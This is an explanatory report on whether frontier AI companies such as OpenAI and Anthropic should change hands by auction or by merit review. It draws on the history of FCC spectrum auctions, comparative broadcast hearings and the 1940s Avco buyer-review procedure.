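# Auctions and merit review as ways to transfer control of frontier AI developers

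## What is sold when an AI company changes hands, and two ways to choose the buyer

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models that are among the most capable of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Control of such a company is the legal power to direct it, usually by appointing its board, and a transfer of control is any transaction that gives that power to a different person or body. Most transfers are sales or mergers, but a restructuring can also transfer control. The result affects outsiders because whoever directs a frontier developer decides how thoroughly it tests its models and whether it releases them.

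Company owners mostly sell by private negotiation, to whichever buyer they like. Governments that hand out valuable rights have tended to use more formal methods, such as auctions and merit reviews. In an auction, the seller announces the rules, and the bids determine who gets the asset and what the winner pays. In a merit review, an official or a board judges who is fit, or fittest, to hold it. Both ideas came up in the dispute over OpenAI's restructuring, when opponents demanded an auction and the company instead settled terms with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The United States has used both methods for much longer to license radio spectrum, the frequencies that broadcasters and mobile networks use.

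AI developers have begun to change hands. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, now owns the developer xAI. In September 2026 two smaller developers, Cohere of Canada and Aleph Alpha of Germany, agreed to merge in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion (Deutscher 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*).

### What control consists of

In a standard company, whoever buys most of the shares gets most of the profits and picks the directors. The largest AI developers have separated the right to profits from the power to pick directors.

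OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, an October 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with 26% of the equity in the for-profit company, Microsoft with roughly 27%, and employees and other investors with the rest. Yet the Foundation alone appoints every director of the for-profit company, and can replace them at any time. According to the OpenAI Foundation, a committee of its board also oversees safety and security practices across the whole organisation. Someone who wanted to run OpenAI would need the Foundation's appointment rights, which buying Microsoft's entire stake would not provide.

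Anthropic has gone further and put votes and profits into separate kinds of share. The table is based on *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026).

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
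| A | Public investors, the co-founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F (a single share) | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of the general vote, which covers the directors the trust does not choose | None |
| T (a single share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company | Elects a majority of the board | None |
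| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

In November 2026 Anthropic closed its public offering at $83 a share, for about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026). It sold another $26 billion of Class N shares to seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Investors paid about $119.5 billion in all, but their shares did not give them control of the company. Anthropic had told investors that holders of Class A shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

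Control of Anthropic could still move without a sale. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the co-founders cannot agree on how to use their Class F share, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The share disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the arrangement as leaving the founders in charge for now, since they and the employees can together overrule the trust. He expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left.

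SpaceX is closer to the usual pattern for a technology company with a dominant founder. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each Class B share carries ten votes and Class B holders elect a majority of the board, so Musk can decide who directs SpaceX and therefore xAI.

The buyer of an AI company legally acquires votes and board seats, which give it control mostly over model weights, computing capacity and staff. Weights are the numbers that training produces and that a computer needs to run the model. They are stored as a file, so a seller or a thief could keep a copy.

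A buyer who acquires an AI company's computing capacity also takes on the obligation to pay for it. Anthropic's filing shows $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion, presumably because he counts more than leases. Few organisations in the world could meet obligations of either size, and an auction works much less well with two or three eligible bidders than with twenty.

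Staff can move to another company without a sale of their employer. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion to license the model-building software of Poolside, a developer of coding models, and to hire 109 of its people (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*). The deal was not formally an acquisition. Nvidia separately invested $1 billion, and Poolside will continue to operate independently, according to 杨, *英伟达拟斥资60亿美元获Poolside AI模型授权*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Nvidia had reportedly used a similar structure with the chip designer Groq, paying about $20 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hiring most of the staff. Some legislators object that such deals avoid merger review. They would also avoid a safety review that began only when control changed hands.

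### What each method finds out

In an auction, buyers compete, and their offers show what the asset is worth to them. Economists call this price discovery. When bids rise, the price stops just above the level at which the second-highest bidder drops out, so the seller learns that bidder's limit fairly exactly. Without an auction, people can only argue about value, as they did over OpenAI. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts Mowshowitz's argument that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. But the seller can't learn from a bid what the bidder intends to do with the company.

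In a merit review, a reviewer tries to find that out directly by reading plans, checking records and hearing witnesses, and then judges whether the candidates are fit. The reviewer may rank the candidates, as the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did in its trial-like "comparative hearings" for licences. Alternatively, the reviewer may screen them, which means testing each buyer against a standard and excluding those who fail, whatever they would pay. Ranking is harder because the reviewer has to say which of two acceptable candidates is better, mostly on evidence that the candidates themselves have written.

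A government can also attach a public-interest condition to a licence or to its approval of a sale. This is a duty to the public that binds whoever takes the asset, and it reveals who still wants the asset with the duty attached. It can be used with either an auction or merit review. In an auction, it can even put a rough price on the duty, because bidders who expect to bear a cost will bid less. If a duty that looks costly doesn't lower the bids, the bidders may have found a cheap way to perform it, or they may not expect anyone to enforce it.

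### The arguments for and against

Two FCC officials, Kwerel and Strack (2001), argued for auctions in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, after the agency had held 32 of them and raised more than $32 billion. They argued that auctions are quick and that the objective criterion leaves less room for favouritism. They also argued that hearings waste effort, because applicants improve their chances by paying lawyers, engineers and lobbyists, whose work on the application produces little for anyone else. Bidders improve their chances by offering more money, which the Treasury can spend. Their bids also give the government information about the value of spectrum that it can use in later decisions.

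The central claim made for auctions is that the party that values a licence most will generally serve the public best, because it expects to earn the most from customers. This is plausible for phone service, but profit and public benefit are less closely linked for a frontier AI developer. Suppose two bidders each expect a developer to earn $100 billion before the cost of safety work, and one plans to spend $15 billion on testing and security while the other plans to spend $5 billion. The first can bid no more than $85 billion without losing money. The second can outbid it and still keep almost $10 billion. If the second bidder's lower safety spending leads to an accident, much of the damage falls on people who were not party to the sale. Economists call this an externality, and auction theorists have formally analysed such cases.

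The example assumes that spending on safety brings the owner no financial return, which could be wrong. Customers may pay more for models they trust, and courts may make a developer pay for the harm it causes. The more of the damage the owner bears, the more a careful buyer can afford to bid. So the worry that the highest bidder will be the one planning to spend least on safety is strongest for harms too large for any company to pay for.

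People also disagree about whether paying a high price changes how the winner behaves. Kwerel and Strack hold that it doesn't, because the money is already spent and a sensible owner sets prices and investment by looking at future costs and revenues. An owner that overpaid may go bankrupt, but then the investors take the loss and someone else runs the network. *FCC Licensing* (Blake 1994), a communications lawyer's essay from the first months of US spectrum auctions, predicted that winners that had bid too much would ask the FCC to excuse them from construction deadlines and service requirements. Some had already asked for more time to pay. Both views can be right, since Kwerel and Strack describe the choices of a solvent owner and Blake describes the requests of an indebted one. An indebted owner of an AI company might try to postpone safety testing, since it is one of the easier costs to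 put off.

Even people who favour auctions think they need careful design. Klemperer, an economist who helped to design Britain's sale of mobile licences, conceded in *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (2002) that many auctions "have worked very badly", including some that leading academics had helped to design.

Merit review is attractive because the reviewer can count harms that no bidder pays for. A reviewer of an AI sale could ask how a buyer had guarded its existing models, or whether it had ever delayed a release over a failed test. *Spectrum Licensing and Flexible Beauty Contest Designs* (Madden, Bohlin and Tran, 2013) considers a similar argument about spectrum ("beauty contest" is the trade's name for a comparative review). The argument, which comes from the economist John McMillan, is that flexible reviews let regulators pursue social goals, such as getting networks built.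 The paper treats this as a hypothesis to test, which seems right.

Blake describes how merit review went wrong in the FCC's hearings. Once the agency had made its criteria clear, applicants organized themselves to score well on them, and made promises about programming and ownership that they kept briefly or never. Applicants soon looked so alike that the FCC had to choose between them on trivial grounds. In one well-known case, an applicant gained an advantage by promising more restrooms at its station. Hearings and appeals often took more than a decade. A frontier developer could hardly wait even a year, because its best researchers could leave in the meantime. Kwerel and Strack add that hearings are open to political pressure.

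An obvious compromise is to screen applicants, hold an auction among those who qualify, and impose conditions on the winner. Blake reports a judge's observation that hearings might be good at producing a pool of strong applicants but poor at choosing among the last two or three. He wrote that defenders of auctions would favor setting high qualifying standards and tough performance requirements, then letting price decide. But he doubted that the FCC would ever do this properly, because the government was too intent on raising money. A further difficulty for AI is that someone would have to write a safety standard precise enough that a buyer could fail it.

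### Three decisions that people confuse

People debating auctions tend to confuse the first award of a right with its later sale and with the rules that bind any holder.

Spectrum auctions are used for the first award of a licence. Congress allowed the FCC to auction new licences for which applicants compete, but not renewals. Even for new licences, the agency decides what each band of frequencies is for before the auction. When the first auction opened in July 1994, a senior FCC official declared that users would now decide this for themselves, and Blake disagreed.

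In a later sale, the licensee finds a buyer and agrees a price, but the sale can go ahead only if the FCC decides that it serves the public interest. Since 1952 Congress has barred the agency from considering in that review whether someone else would make a better owner. Resale can undo whatever the first award achieved. In the 1980s the FCC gave out cellular licences by lottery, and the winners routinely sold them to phone companies, so price determined the operator after all. Kwerel and Strack regard resale as a useful way to correct mistakes. But it can also defeat the purpose of choosing the first holder for safety, unless the next buyer is reviewed too.

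The rules that bind a holder are separate from the method of choosing one. Kwerel and Strack point out that a licence can carry the same duties whether its holder was chosen by auction, hearing or lottery. Much of the fear of auctions is really a fear of weak rules, which a merit review would not fix.

Frontier developers hardly have a first award, because founders start a company and investors fund it without a government picking them from a field of applicants. Nearly all the important questions arise at the later sale. The duties that would bind a new owner come from general law and the company's own charter. Anthropic, for instance, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside those of its stockholders. An owner with enough votes can usually change a charter, which makes it weaker in this respect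 than a licence condition.

### How far spectrum licences are a guide

Spectrum is a useful comparison because it comes closest to an experiment: one government tried several methods on much the same asset over many decades, and left a record of who won and what became of their promises. But a licence is uniform and revocable. One licence for a given band and city is much like another, and if the holder misbehaves, the government can take it back intact and give it to someone else. A company is made of people who can leave and weights that anyone with access can copy, so a regulator that removed a bad owner might find the staff gone and the models running elsewhere. Kwerel and Strack's reassurance about bankruptcy, that useful equipment stays in service under a new owner, is weaker for the same reason. The harm is also simpler with spectrum. The main injury one licensee can do to another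 is interference, and engineers can write limits on it that apply to every holder, which is why Kwerel and Strack could set the subject aside in a paragraph and compare auctions with hearings on other grounds. Nobody can yet write an equally exact limit for the harm a frontier model might do, so more depends on who the owner is.

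## Comparative hearings for broadcast licences, 1945 to 1993

For almost fifty years the FCC used comparative hearings to choose among applicants who wanted the same radio or television frequency in the same area. Congress had told the agency to license stations according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", but hadn't said how to choose between two applicants who both met that test.

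### Why the FCC had to compare applicants

The obligation dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Ashbacker Radio Corp. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1945), which arose from a dispute over one frequency in western Michigan. In March 1944 the Fetzer Broadcasting Company applied to build a station in Grand Rapids at 1230 kilocycles. Two months later Ashbacker, which ran a station in Muskegon, applied to move to the same frequency. The FCC found that the two stations would cause each other "intolerable interference". The applications were therefore mutually exclusive, meaning that the agency could grant only one. In June it granted Fetzer's without a hearing and, on the same day, ordered a hearing on Ashbacker's.

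Under the Communications Act, the FCC could grant an application without a hearing but had to offer one before refusing an application. The agency argued that it had not refused Ashbacker's application, since the company could still make its case at a hearing. The Court's majority thought that hearing would be meaningless because the FCC had already granted the frequency to Fetzer. Ashbacker would in effect have to get Fetzer's grant revoked, which was much harder than winning a free frequency. The FCC therefore had to hear both applicants before choosing either.

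The majority took no position on whether this was wise policy. Justice Felix Frankfurter, dissenting, thought Congress had not asked for it. He assumed the FCC had already compared the two applications carefully, and he warned against imposing courtroom procedure on agencies that Congress had set up to work more flexibly.

*Ashbacker* gave applicants a right to a comparison but did not specify a method. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews FCC licensing decisions, set one out in *Johnston Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1949). It required the FCC to make findings on every real difference that the parties raised, support them with evidence, weigh them all together and state its reasons. The court declined to fix a list of criteria, expecting rivals with money at stake to find each other's weaknesses without one. That expectation was probably right,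 but the lack of a list also gave every applicant a reason to contest everything.

### How a case proceeded, and how long it took

An applicant for a new station applied for a construction permit and had to show that it was legally, financially and technically qualified. If two or more qualified applicants wanted the same frequency, the FCC sent them to a hearing and listed the issues to be decided. The applicants demanded documents from one another, asked for more issues to be added and called witnesses before an administrative law judge, an agency official who acts as a trial judge. The parties then had 30 to 90 days to propose findings, and the judge took about six months to write a decision, according to the FCC's *Implementation of Section 309(j) of the Communications Act* (1998), the order that replaced these hearings with auctions. In later decades, a losing applicant could appeal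 to the agency's Review Board, then to the commissioners and finally to the D.C. Circuit.

Some television cases had taken more than four years from application to final decision by 1957, according to *Communications Act Amendments, 1952* (1957) by Fisher, a Washington lawyer. He wrote that 35% of broadcast applications had to go through a hearing and that lawyers told clients to expect an ordinary case to take at least two years. He partly blamed amendments that Congress had passed in 1952 to make hearings fairer. Hearing examiners, as the judges were then called, could no longer discuss a case privately with anyone, even another examiner, and the staff who summarised the evidence for the commissioners could not recommend a result. Fisher doubted that these changes had made decisions any better or fairer. He thought that when several applicants were well qualified, listeners might gain more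 from a prompt choice than from the most just one.

The 1952 rules separated the commissioners from their staff but did little about people outside the agency, who in Fisher's view exerted most of the pressure. He was sure the pressure had some effect, though nobody could measure how much. The commissioners who judged licence contests also wrote rules for the industry, and for that work they were supposed to talk to broadcasters privately. They also depended on Congress for their budget. Winning a licence could be lucrative, and a Pittsburgh television station sold for $9.75 million in 1955. In September 1957 *Harper's Magazine* ran an article called "The Scandal in TV Licensing". In March 1958 a commissioner, Richard Mack, resigned after a House inquiry heard that he had accepted money from a friend who favoured one applicant for a Miami television channel.

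### The 1965 criteria

Until 1965 the FCC gave different weight to the same facts in different cases. In 1947 it expressed a mild preference for owners who would run their stations themselves, an arrangement it called the "integration" of ownership and management. Three years later it gave a licence to the applicant with the least integration of the three it compared. In July 1965 it adopted a Policy Statement on Comparative Broadcast Hearings to make decisions more consistent and hearings shorter. The statement set two aims: the best practicable service to the public, and the widest possible spread of control over the mass media.

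The statement named six criteria, which Petro lists in *A New Trial for Solomon* (1996). The account of them below also draws on BM/E Magazine's trade handbook, *Interpreting FCC Broadcast Rules & Regulations* (1968).

| Criterion | What the FCC looked at | What it hoped to predict or secure |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification of control | The applicant's interests in other media, especially large or nearby ones | A wider range of viewpoints, and competition |
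| Full-time participation by owners (integration) | The hours owners would work at the station and the jobs they would do, with extra credit for local residence, civic activity and experience | Sensitivity to the area's changing needs, and programmes to meet them |
| Proposed programme service | Substantial differences between plans, and contacts with local groups | Programmes that suited the area |
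| Past broadcast record | Unusually good or unusually poor records only | Unusually good or poor service in future |
| Efficient use of frequency | The area and population that the signal would reach | How many people would receive the service |
| Character | Significant deficiencies, if the FCC had made them an issue in the case | Whether the applicant was fit to hold a licence |

The FCC took little evidence on some of these criteria. It ordinarily refused to hear about rivals' programme plans because they looked so alike. It ignored an average record because it expected average performance from everyone, and it gave experience little weight, partly to avoid discouraging newcomers. These choices shortened hearings but excluded much of the evidence about what an applicant had broadcast or would broadcast. The FCC then decided many cases on the owners' promises about how many hours they would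 work at the station.

Two commissioners had predicted these problems. Robert E. Lee pointed out that the winner could sell the station to someone who would have lost the hearing. Rosel Hyde expected applicants to "mold" their proposals to the announced standards until only trivial differences remained. He also objected that a novice who promised to manage the station would beat a more prudent applicant who planned to hire a professional.

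### Applicant groups built to fit

In the early 1980s the FCC made two changes that made it much easier for applicants to promise integration. From 1981 it ignored passive investors when it calculated integration, if they promised to stay out of the station's affairs. An applicant could then raise nearly all its money from outsiders and still claim that its owners would manage the station. In 1982 the FCC cut from three years to one the time that a winner normally had to keep a station. It had adopted the three-year rule in 1962 because quick resales were increasing and the sellers had failed to provide the service they had proposed.

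Petro notes that the investor rule helped minority and women applicants raise capital, and that allowing earlier sales let struggling stations pass to people who could run them better. But a group could now recruit someone with the right attributes as its nominal manager, win the licence and sell the station a year later for far more than it had spent. In one case the FCC gave full credit to a partnership whose managing partner had paid $10 for 10% of the equity. It refused credit to some other groups, including one whose proposed manager was a 21-year-old housekeeper with no business experience and little idea of what running a station involved.

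By then the FCC was measuring integration with a formula. Each owner who promised to work at the station earned

10,000 × (share of ownership) × (weekly hours ÷ 40)²

and the agency added up the scores. A sole owner who promised 40 hours a week scored 10,000, and one who promised 36 scored 8,100. The FCC treated a lead of 1,250 points as "clear", and no amount of local knowledge or experience could overcome a clear lead. Promising 37 hours instead of 40 was enough to fall that far behind. So a newcomer to both broadcasting and the town who promised 40 hours would beat a lifelong resident and veteran broadcaster who promised 36.

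### The contest for Selbyville

The case that ended this system concerned a low-power FM station for Selbyville, Delaware, and Ocean City, Maryland. Nine applicants originally sought the station, and four remained when the hearing judge decided, according to the D.C. Circuit's 1992 opinion in *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission*.

| Applicant | Proposed manager | Integration claimed | People served |
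|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor Broadcasting | Herman Stamps, a retired dentist and one of four partners | 100% | 33,350 |
| Galaxy Communications | Alexander Soroka, its owner, a retired Westinghouse employee | 100% | 39,753 |
| Selbyville Broadcasting | Rita Capobianchi, its owner, director of operations at her husband's engineering firm | 100% | 33,644 |
| Susan Bechtel | An experienced manager, whom she would hire | None | 40,465 |

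None of the four proposed owners had experience running a station. Bechtel had spent holidays in the area for about 40 years, and her husband was a communications lawyer. Her signal would have reached 7,115 (about 21%) more people than Anchor's. Her advantage over Galaxy was less than 2%, so the dispute about coverage was mainly between her and Anchor.

In 1989 the judge gave Bechtel only a "very slight" preference for coverage, because the numbers were small and at least five stations already served the area. Anchor and Galaxy's full integration credit easily outweighed that preference. He chose Anchor over Galaxy largely because Anchor's owners were Black, which enhanced its integration credit.

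In 1990 the Review Board gave the station to Galaxy instead. Stamps had promised to move to Selbyville and work there full time, but he had several homes elsewhere and would not commit to selling any of them. His three partners, who had been his friends for 25 years, had promised not to discuss the station with him. When asked how this would work, Stamps replied, "I mean there's a real world, and then there's this." The Board didn't believe the arrangement. In 1991 the commissioners accepted it and restored Anchor's victory. They dismissed Bechtel's objection to the preference itself in a footnote.

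The Board and the commissioners disagreed about whether Stamps, a retired man, would keep his promise to move to a small town, which no hearing could settle. The D.C. Circuit accepted the commissioners' view of him, mainly because the judge who had heard him testify had believed him. But it ordered the FCC to answer Bechtel's objection. She had challenged the agency and her rivals to name one applicant in the previous ten years who had won on integration and then run the station as promised for substantially more than a year. None had offered an example.

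### Why the court struck down the preference

In its second attempt to answer, the FCC argued that owner-managers had better incentives than employees, took more interest in their stations and heard more from the public. It also argued that integration of ownership and management was an objective test. In December 1993, a different panel of the D.C. Circuit rejected all these arguments in *Bechtel v. Federal Communications Commission*.

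Because the FCC had adopted the preference in a policy statement, without the public notice and comment required for a binding rule, it had to be ready to defend the preference in each case as if it were new. The court first found that almost nothing held a winner to its promise. The station had to report any departure from its integration plan one year after going on air, but the FCC required no reports after that. A departure apparently had no consequences unless the applicant had lied about its intentions. The owner could also sell the station after the first year, and the FCC didn't ask whether the buyer would manage it. Bechtel argued that a better transmitter would serve people for much longer than a temporary owner-manager. The FCC couldn't answer her, because it had never found out how long winners kept their promises. The judges assumed that some must have kept them for more than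 a year, but the FCC still hadn't identified one.

The FCC also had no evidence that owner-managers provided better service, and asked the court to defer to its "predictive judgments". The judges replied that the FCC had had 28 years to test its predictions, and that an agency must check whether its policies work. They also found the predictions implausible, since ordinary companies have every reason to please customers but don't generally insist that owners manage the business. This argument is weaker than the first, because what pleases customers and advertisers may differ from what the FCC wanted for the public. The lack of evidence also doesn't show that owner-managers ran worse stations, since nobody had compared them with other stations.

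The court also found the FCC's specific arguments weak. The FCC claimed that managers would work harder if their own money was at risk, but it gave credit for owners' votes rather than their share of the profit, as the case of the partner who paid $10 had shown. It also claimed that owners who managed their stations took more interest in them. That may have been true when only keen owners offered to manage, but once the offer helped win licences, every applicant had a reason to make it. The FCC argued too that these owners would hear more from the public. The court thought that knowing the community mattered far more than reading the station's mail, yet the FCC gave even long-time residents only a minor enhancement.

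The judges called the formula's objectivity an illusion. The FCC had no data to justify squaring the hours, and it usually accepted the promised hours at face value. It also had to decide which jobs counted as management, and had treated a community affairs director as a manager in one case but not in another. The court held that the preference was "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for an agency decision without adequate reasons, and ordered the FCC to reconsider Bechtel's application without it.

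The court struck down one criterion, but it also had broader doubts about choosing broadcasters on merit. It reasoned that if the FCC ever found traits that reliably identified good broadcasters, applicants would imitate them and the test would stop working, while relying on the commissioners' intuition instead would invite corruption. Any merit review of AI buyers that rewarded visible signs of caution would also encourage imitation. If a reviewer gave credit for the size of a safety team, a buyer could assemble a large one for the review and disband it a year later. Evidence of past conduct would be harder to fake, and the judges found it odd that the FCC gave track records so little weight.

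### What can be said for the hearings

The FCC believed that the best way to get a variety of viewpoints on the air was to license as many separate owners as possible. A comparative hearing let it consider the harm of one owner acquiring several of a town's news outlets. Evidence on this criterion was also firmer than evidence on integration, because rivals could check an applicant's existing holdings. The 1993 ruling did not change this criterion. Its weakness was resale, as Lee had warned, though general limits on multiple ownership also applied to later buyers.

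Hearings could also reveal real differences in local service. In the *Johnston* case, two Birmingham applicants who each already ran a station wanted the same frequency, and the FCC found them nearly equal on residence, experience and participation. But one already actively encouraged broadcasts on controversial local issues and cooperated with civic groups, and proposed to continue. The FCC found no sign that the other had made or would make such an effort. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a legitimate reason to prefer the first, and held that comparing programme proposals was not censorship so long as the FCC ignored the applicants' opinions. The judges who later decided *Bechtel* were more uneasy about a government agency deciding what people should see and hear.

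The strongest defence of comparative hearings is that the FCC had to give reasons in public. Applicants could see the evidence against them, question their rivals and take the decision to court. Bechtel could hardly have shown that the integration preference was unsupported without that record. An auction gives a loser much less to challenge, although it also involves fewer judgements that need explaining. But the FCC's written reasons may not have been the real ones. Fisher observed that the choice in a comparative hearing rested on discretion and experience that the record didn't readily reveal, and the record could not expose private conversations with commissioners. The process was also slow to produce a remedy. The FCC sent the Selbyville applications to a hearing in 1987, and the winner was still undecided six years later.

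### The end of hearings for commercial stations

In February 1994 the FCC froze its comparative cases while it looked for new criteria. Petro counted at least 48 stalled hearings and 12 cases that the D.C. Circuit had sent back to the agency. One contest for a radio station had already lasted more than ten years, during which one applicant died, another divorced and the number of applicants fell from sixteen to three.

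In August 1997 Congress required the FCC to hold auctions when applicants competed for new commercial stations, with narrow exceptions, and ended the use of lotteries for those stations. For competing applications filed before July 1997, the FCC could choose between an auction and a hearing. Many of those applicants settled with one another during a special 180-day window, but about 150 cases with more than 600 applications remained. In its August 1998 order the FCC chose auctions for these too, but postponed a decision on about 20 cases in which noncommercial applicants were also competing.

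The FCC chose auctions mainly because they were faster. It estimated that even a routine hearing took three to five years or more, and its judges would have needed many years to work through over a hundred cases. The judges also had no criteria to apply, because most of the surviving factors, such as local residence and experience, had counted only as additions to an integration score. Commenters disagreed widely about what the new criteria should be. Some wanted only to delete integration, while others proposed new point systems or a choice based on coverage. The FCC expected a court challenge to any new scheme, which it would have needed for little more than this backlog. It also said that auctions would give each frequency to the eligible applicant who valued it most and recover some of that value for the public.

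Many applicants thought it unfair to make them pay after they had spent years preparing for a hearing. Bechtel, one of these applicants, wanted a hearing without the integration preference, and argued that the government could not lawfully change the method for applications already filed. The FCC replied that filing an application had never created a right to a hearing, and that the 1993 ruling had made it impossible to decide the cases as applicants had expected. Congress had limited the bidding in each case to the existing applicants, and the FCC offered to refund their hearing fees.

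Some commenters warned that auction winners would neglect small communities. The FCC replied that Congress had already generally chosen auctions, and that a station's owner had much the same incentive to serve local listeners however it had won the licence. The FCC had no experience with auctioned stations to test this claim, because until 1997 Congress had allowed it to auction only non-broadcast licences.

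## The Avco procedure: choosing the best buyer at the seller's price, 1945 to 1949

Comparative hearings decided who would first hold a licence. When an owner later sold a station, the FCC had to approve the buyer, and for almost four years after the Second World War it also tried to choose the buyer. It let the seller find a buyer and settle the price. Then it invited anyone else who would pay that price to apply, and it could choose a better-qualified applicant over the seller's buyer. This is the closest precedent for a merit review of the sale of an AI developer.

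### How the procedure worked

The procedure came from a 1945 case in which the FCC let the Aviation Corporation, a manufacturer later known as Avco, buy the Crosley company's broadcasting business, including the powerful Cincinnati station WLW. For future sales, the FCC decided it wanted the widest possible choice among buyers. It started using the procedure in October 1945 and wrote formal rules the next year, according to Broadcasting (1949), the radio industry's weekly magazine.

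An owner first agreed a sale in the ordinary way and applied for the FCC's consent. A local advertisement then announced the sale, and the FCC held the application for 60 days. During that time anyone could file a competing application, provided they offered to match the original bid "on the same terms and conditions". If nobody did, the FCC judged the original buyer alone. If a rival applied, the FCC could still approve the original buyer straight away if it concluded that it should. Otherwise, it had to hold a hearing and then approve whichever applicant it considered most fit.

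The seller's contract fixed the price, so nobody could win by offering more money, although Broadcasting called the procedure an "auction plan". The competition therefore showed only that the station was worth at least that price to the rivals. In theory the seller lost nothing, since the FCC's preferred buyer would pay what the original buyer had promised.

### Few rivals, and fewer winners

Rivals hardly ever came forward. Some observers estimated that 30 to 40 of the hundreds of sales the FCC handled under the rule had attracted competing bids. The FCC's *Fifteenth Annual Report* (1950) lists 503 applications to transfer or assign licences and permits in the year to June 1949, and 425 in the year before. Some of those were formalities that no outsider would have wanted to contest, but the share of real sales with a rival was probably still below a tenth. A typical challenger may have been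 H. Neil Black, chief engineer of a station in San Mateo, California, who filed a competing bid for a small station in Grass Valley in early 1949, according to *Broadcasting*'s list of applications.

In several of the contested cases the rivals withdrew before the FCC decided. The FCC approved only a few rivals, and in the best-known of those cases the rival didn't get the station. Mrs W. J. Virgin had agreed to sell KMED, in Medford, Oregon, to Luther Gibson, who owned two stations in California, for a little over $250,000. A group of Medford businessmen filed a competing bid, and the FCC preferred them. Virgin refused to sell to them, saying that their offer was not on the same terms as Gibson's, and the group eventually gave up. The FCC then reinstated Gibson's application, on condition that he and Virgin advertise the sale again, but by that time their contract had expired and they couldn't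 agree on a new one. Gibson told the FCC that he had spent about $40,000 on two and a half years of proceedings and gained nothing from them.

The KMED case showed that the FCC could refuse to let Virgin sell to Gibson but couldn't make her sell to anyone else. The Federal Communications Bar Association, which represented lawyers who practised before the agency, called the Avco rule "futile" for this reason.

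Few people bid because a rival had to pay lawyers and wait for a hearing for the chance to buy a station at a price somebody else had negotiated. The seller might refuse to honour a bargain price with a stranger, and a rival had little to gain by matching a high one. The rule also penalised the original buyer, who had found and valued the station and could then lose it to someone who copied the offer.

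### The sale of WHAS

The largest test of the procedure was the proposed sale of WHAS in Louisville, Kentucky, with its FM and unfinished television stations. The Bingham family owned them through its newspaper company, the *Courier-Journal* and *Times*. In 1948 the family agreed to sell them for about $1,925,000 to Crosley, by then a subsidiary of Avco, whose purchase of WLW had prompted the procedure.

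In October 1948, during the 60 days, Broadcasting reported that several groups were considering rival bids. One consisted of the CBS vice president H. Leslie Atlass, the chewing-gum magnate P. K. Wrigley and the singing cowboy Gene Autry. Another consisted of a former business manager of the Louisville newspapers and some whiskey distillers. The comedian Bob Hope and Fort Industry, a company that owned several stations, also competed with Crosley for WHAS at one time, but both withdrew. On 9 June 1949, the FCC had no competing bids on file for any station.

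That left only Crosley before the FCC. At the hearing, which opened on 28 February 1949, Crosley's president, James Shouse, promised to make WHAS more of a regional station and to get the television station on the air within six months. He also said that Crosley would try to raise the share of commercial programmes from 68% to about 81%. Broadcasting's *WHAS Hearing on Louisville Purchase Underway* (1949) noted that the first week passed with almost no mention of the overlap between WHAS and WLW, which most people considered the main issue. The stations were 89 miles apart, and both broadcast at 50,000 watts on channels that gave them a very long range at night.

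On 23 September 1949 the FCC refused the sale because of the overlap, under its rule against one owner holding two stations of the same kind in the same area. Broadcasting reported that the FCC found the shared territory "so vast", and other night-time service there so limited, that the purchase would make the rule meaningless. The FCC had repealed the Avco procedure three months earlier, but it didn't need the procedure to refuse Crosley, which would have failed this fixed standard whether or not anyone else wanted the station.

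The owners also had another possible buyer after the refusal. By October they were exploring a sale to the Atlass, Wrigley and Autry group, which had been a possible bidder a year earlier. According to Broadcasting, the group offered $1.9 million, plus $80,000 a year in studio rent for ten years and some television expenses, which was roughly what Crosley had offered. So at least one other buyer was apparently willing to match the price, though a full review might have found problems with that group too. The owners were more cautious this time. Before settling on a deal, the newspapers' publisher and Autry each went to talk to the FCC's chairman.

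### Why the FCC gave up

In February 1949 the FCC proposed ending the procedure, and on 9 June it did so with immediate effect, even for sales already under review. Its annual report gives no reasons, but the order, as printed in Broadcasting, gives two. The procedure had not produced the choice between competing buyers that the FCC had hoped for, and in many cases it had caused "severe economic and other hardships" to the people involved in a sale. The bar association had made similar arguments in a petition in autumn 1948, and broadcasters had predicted from the start that the rule would fail.

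These are complaints about cost and a lack of rivals. The order did not find that the FCC had chosen worse buyers than the sellers had, and so few contested cases would have provided little evidence either way.

The FCC had proposed keeping part of the procedure. Most applicants, including buyers of stations, would still advertise locally so that listeners would know about a change, but they would not invite rival bids. The industry objected to that too. In July, *Broadcasting* reported that the FCC no longer saw a useful purpose in the plan, and the agency dropped it on the 15th.

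### The ban on comparing buyers

In 1952 Congress barred the FCC from reviving the procedure by amending section 310(b) of the Communications Act, now section 310(d). The FCC must still find that a sale will serve the public interest, and must treat the buyer as if the buyer were applying for the licence. But it may not consider whether the public would be better served if the licence went to somebody else.

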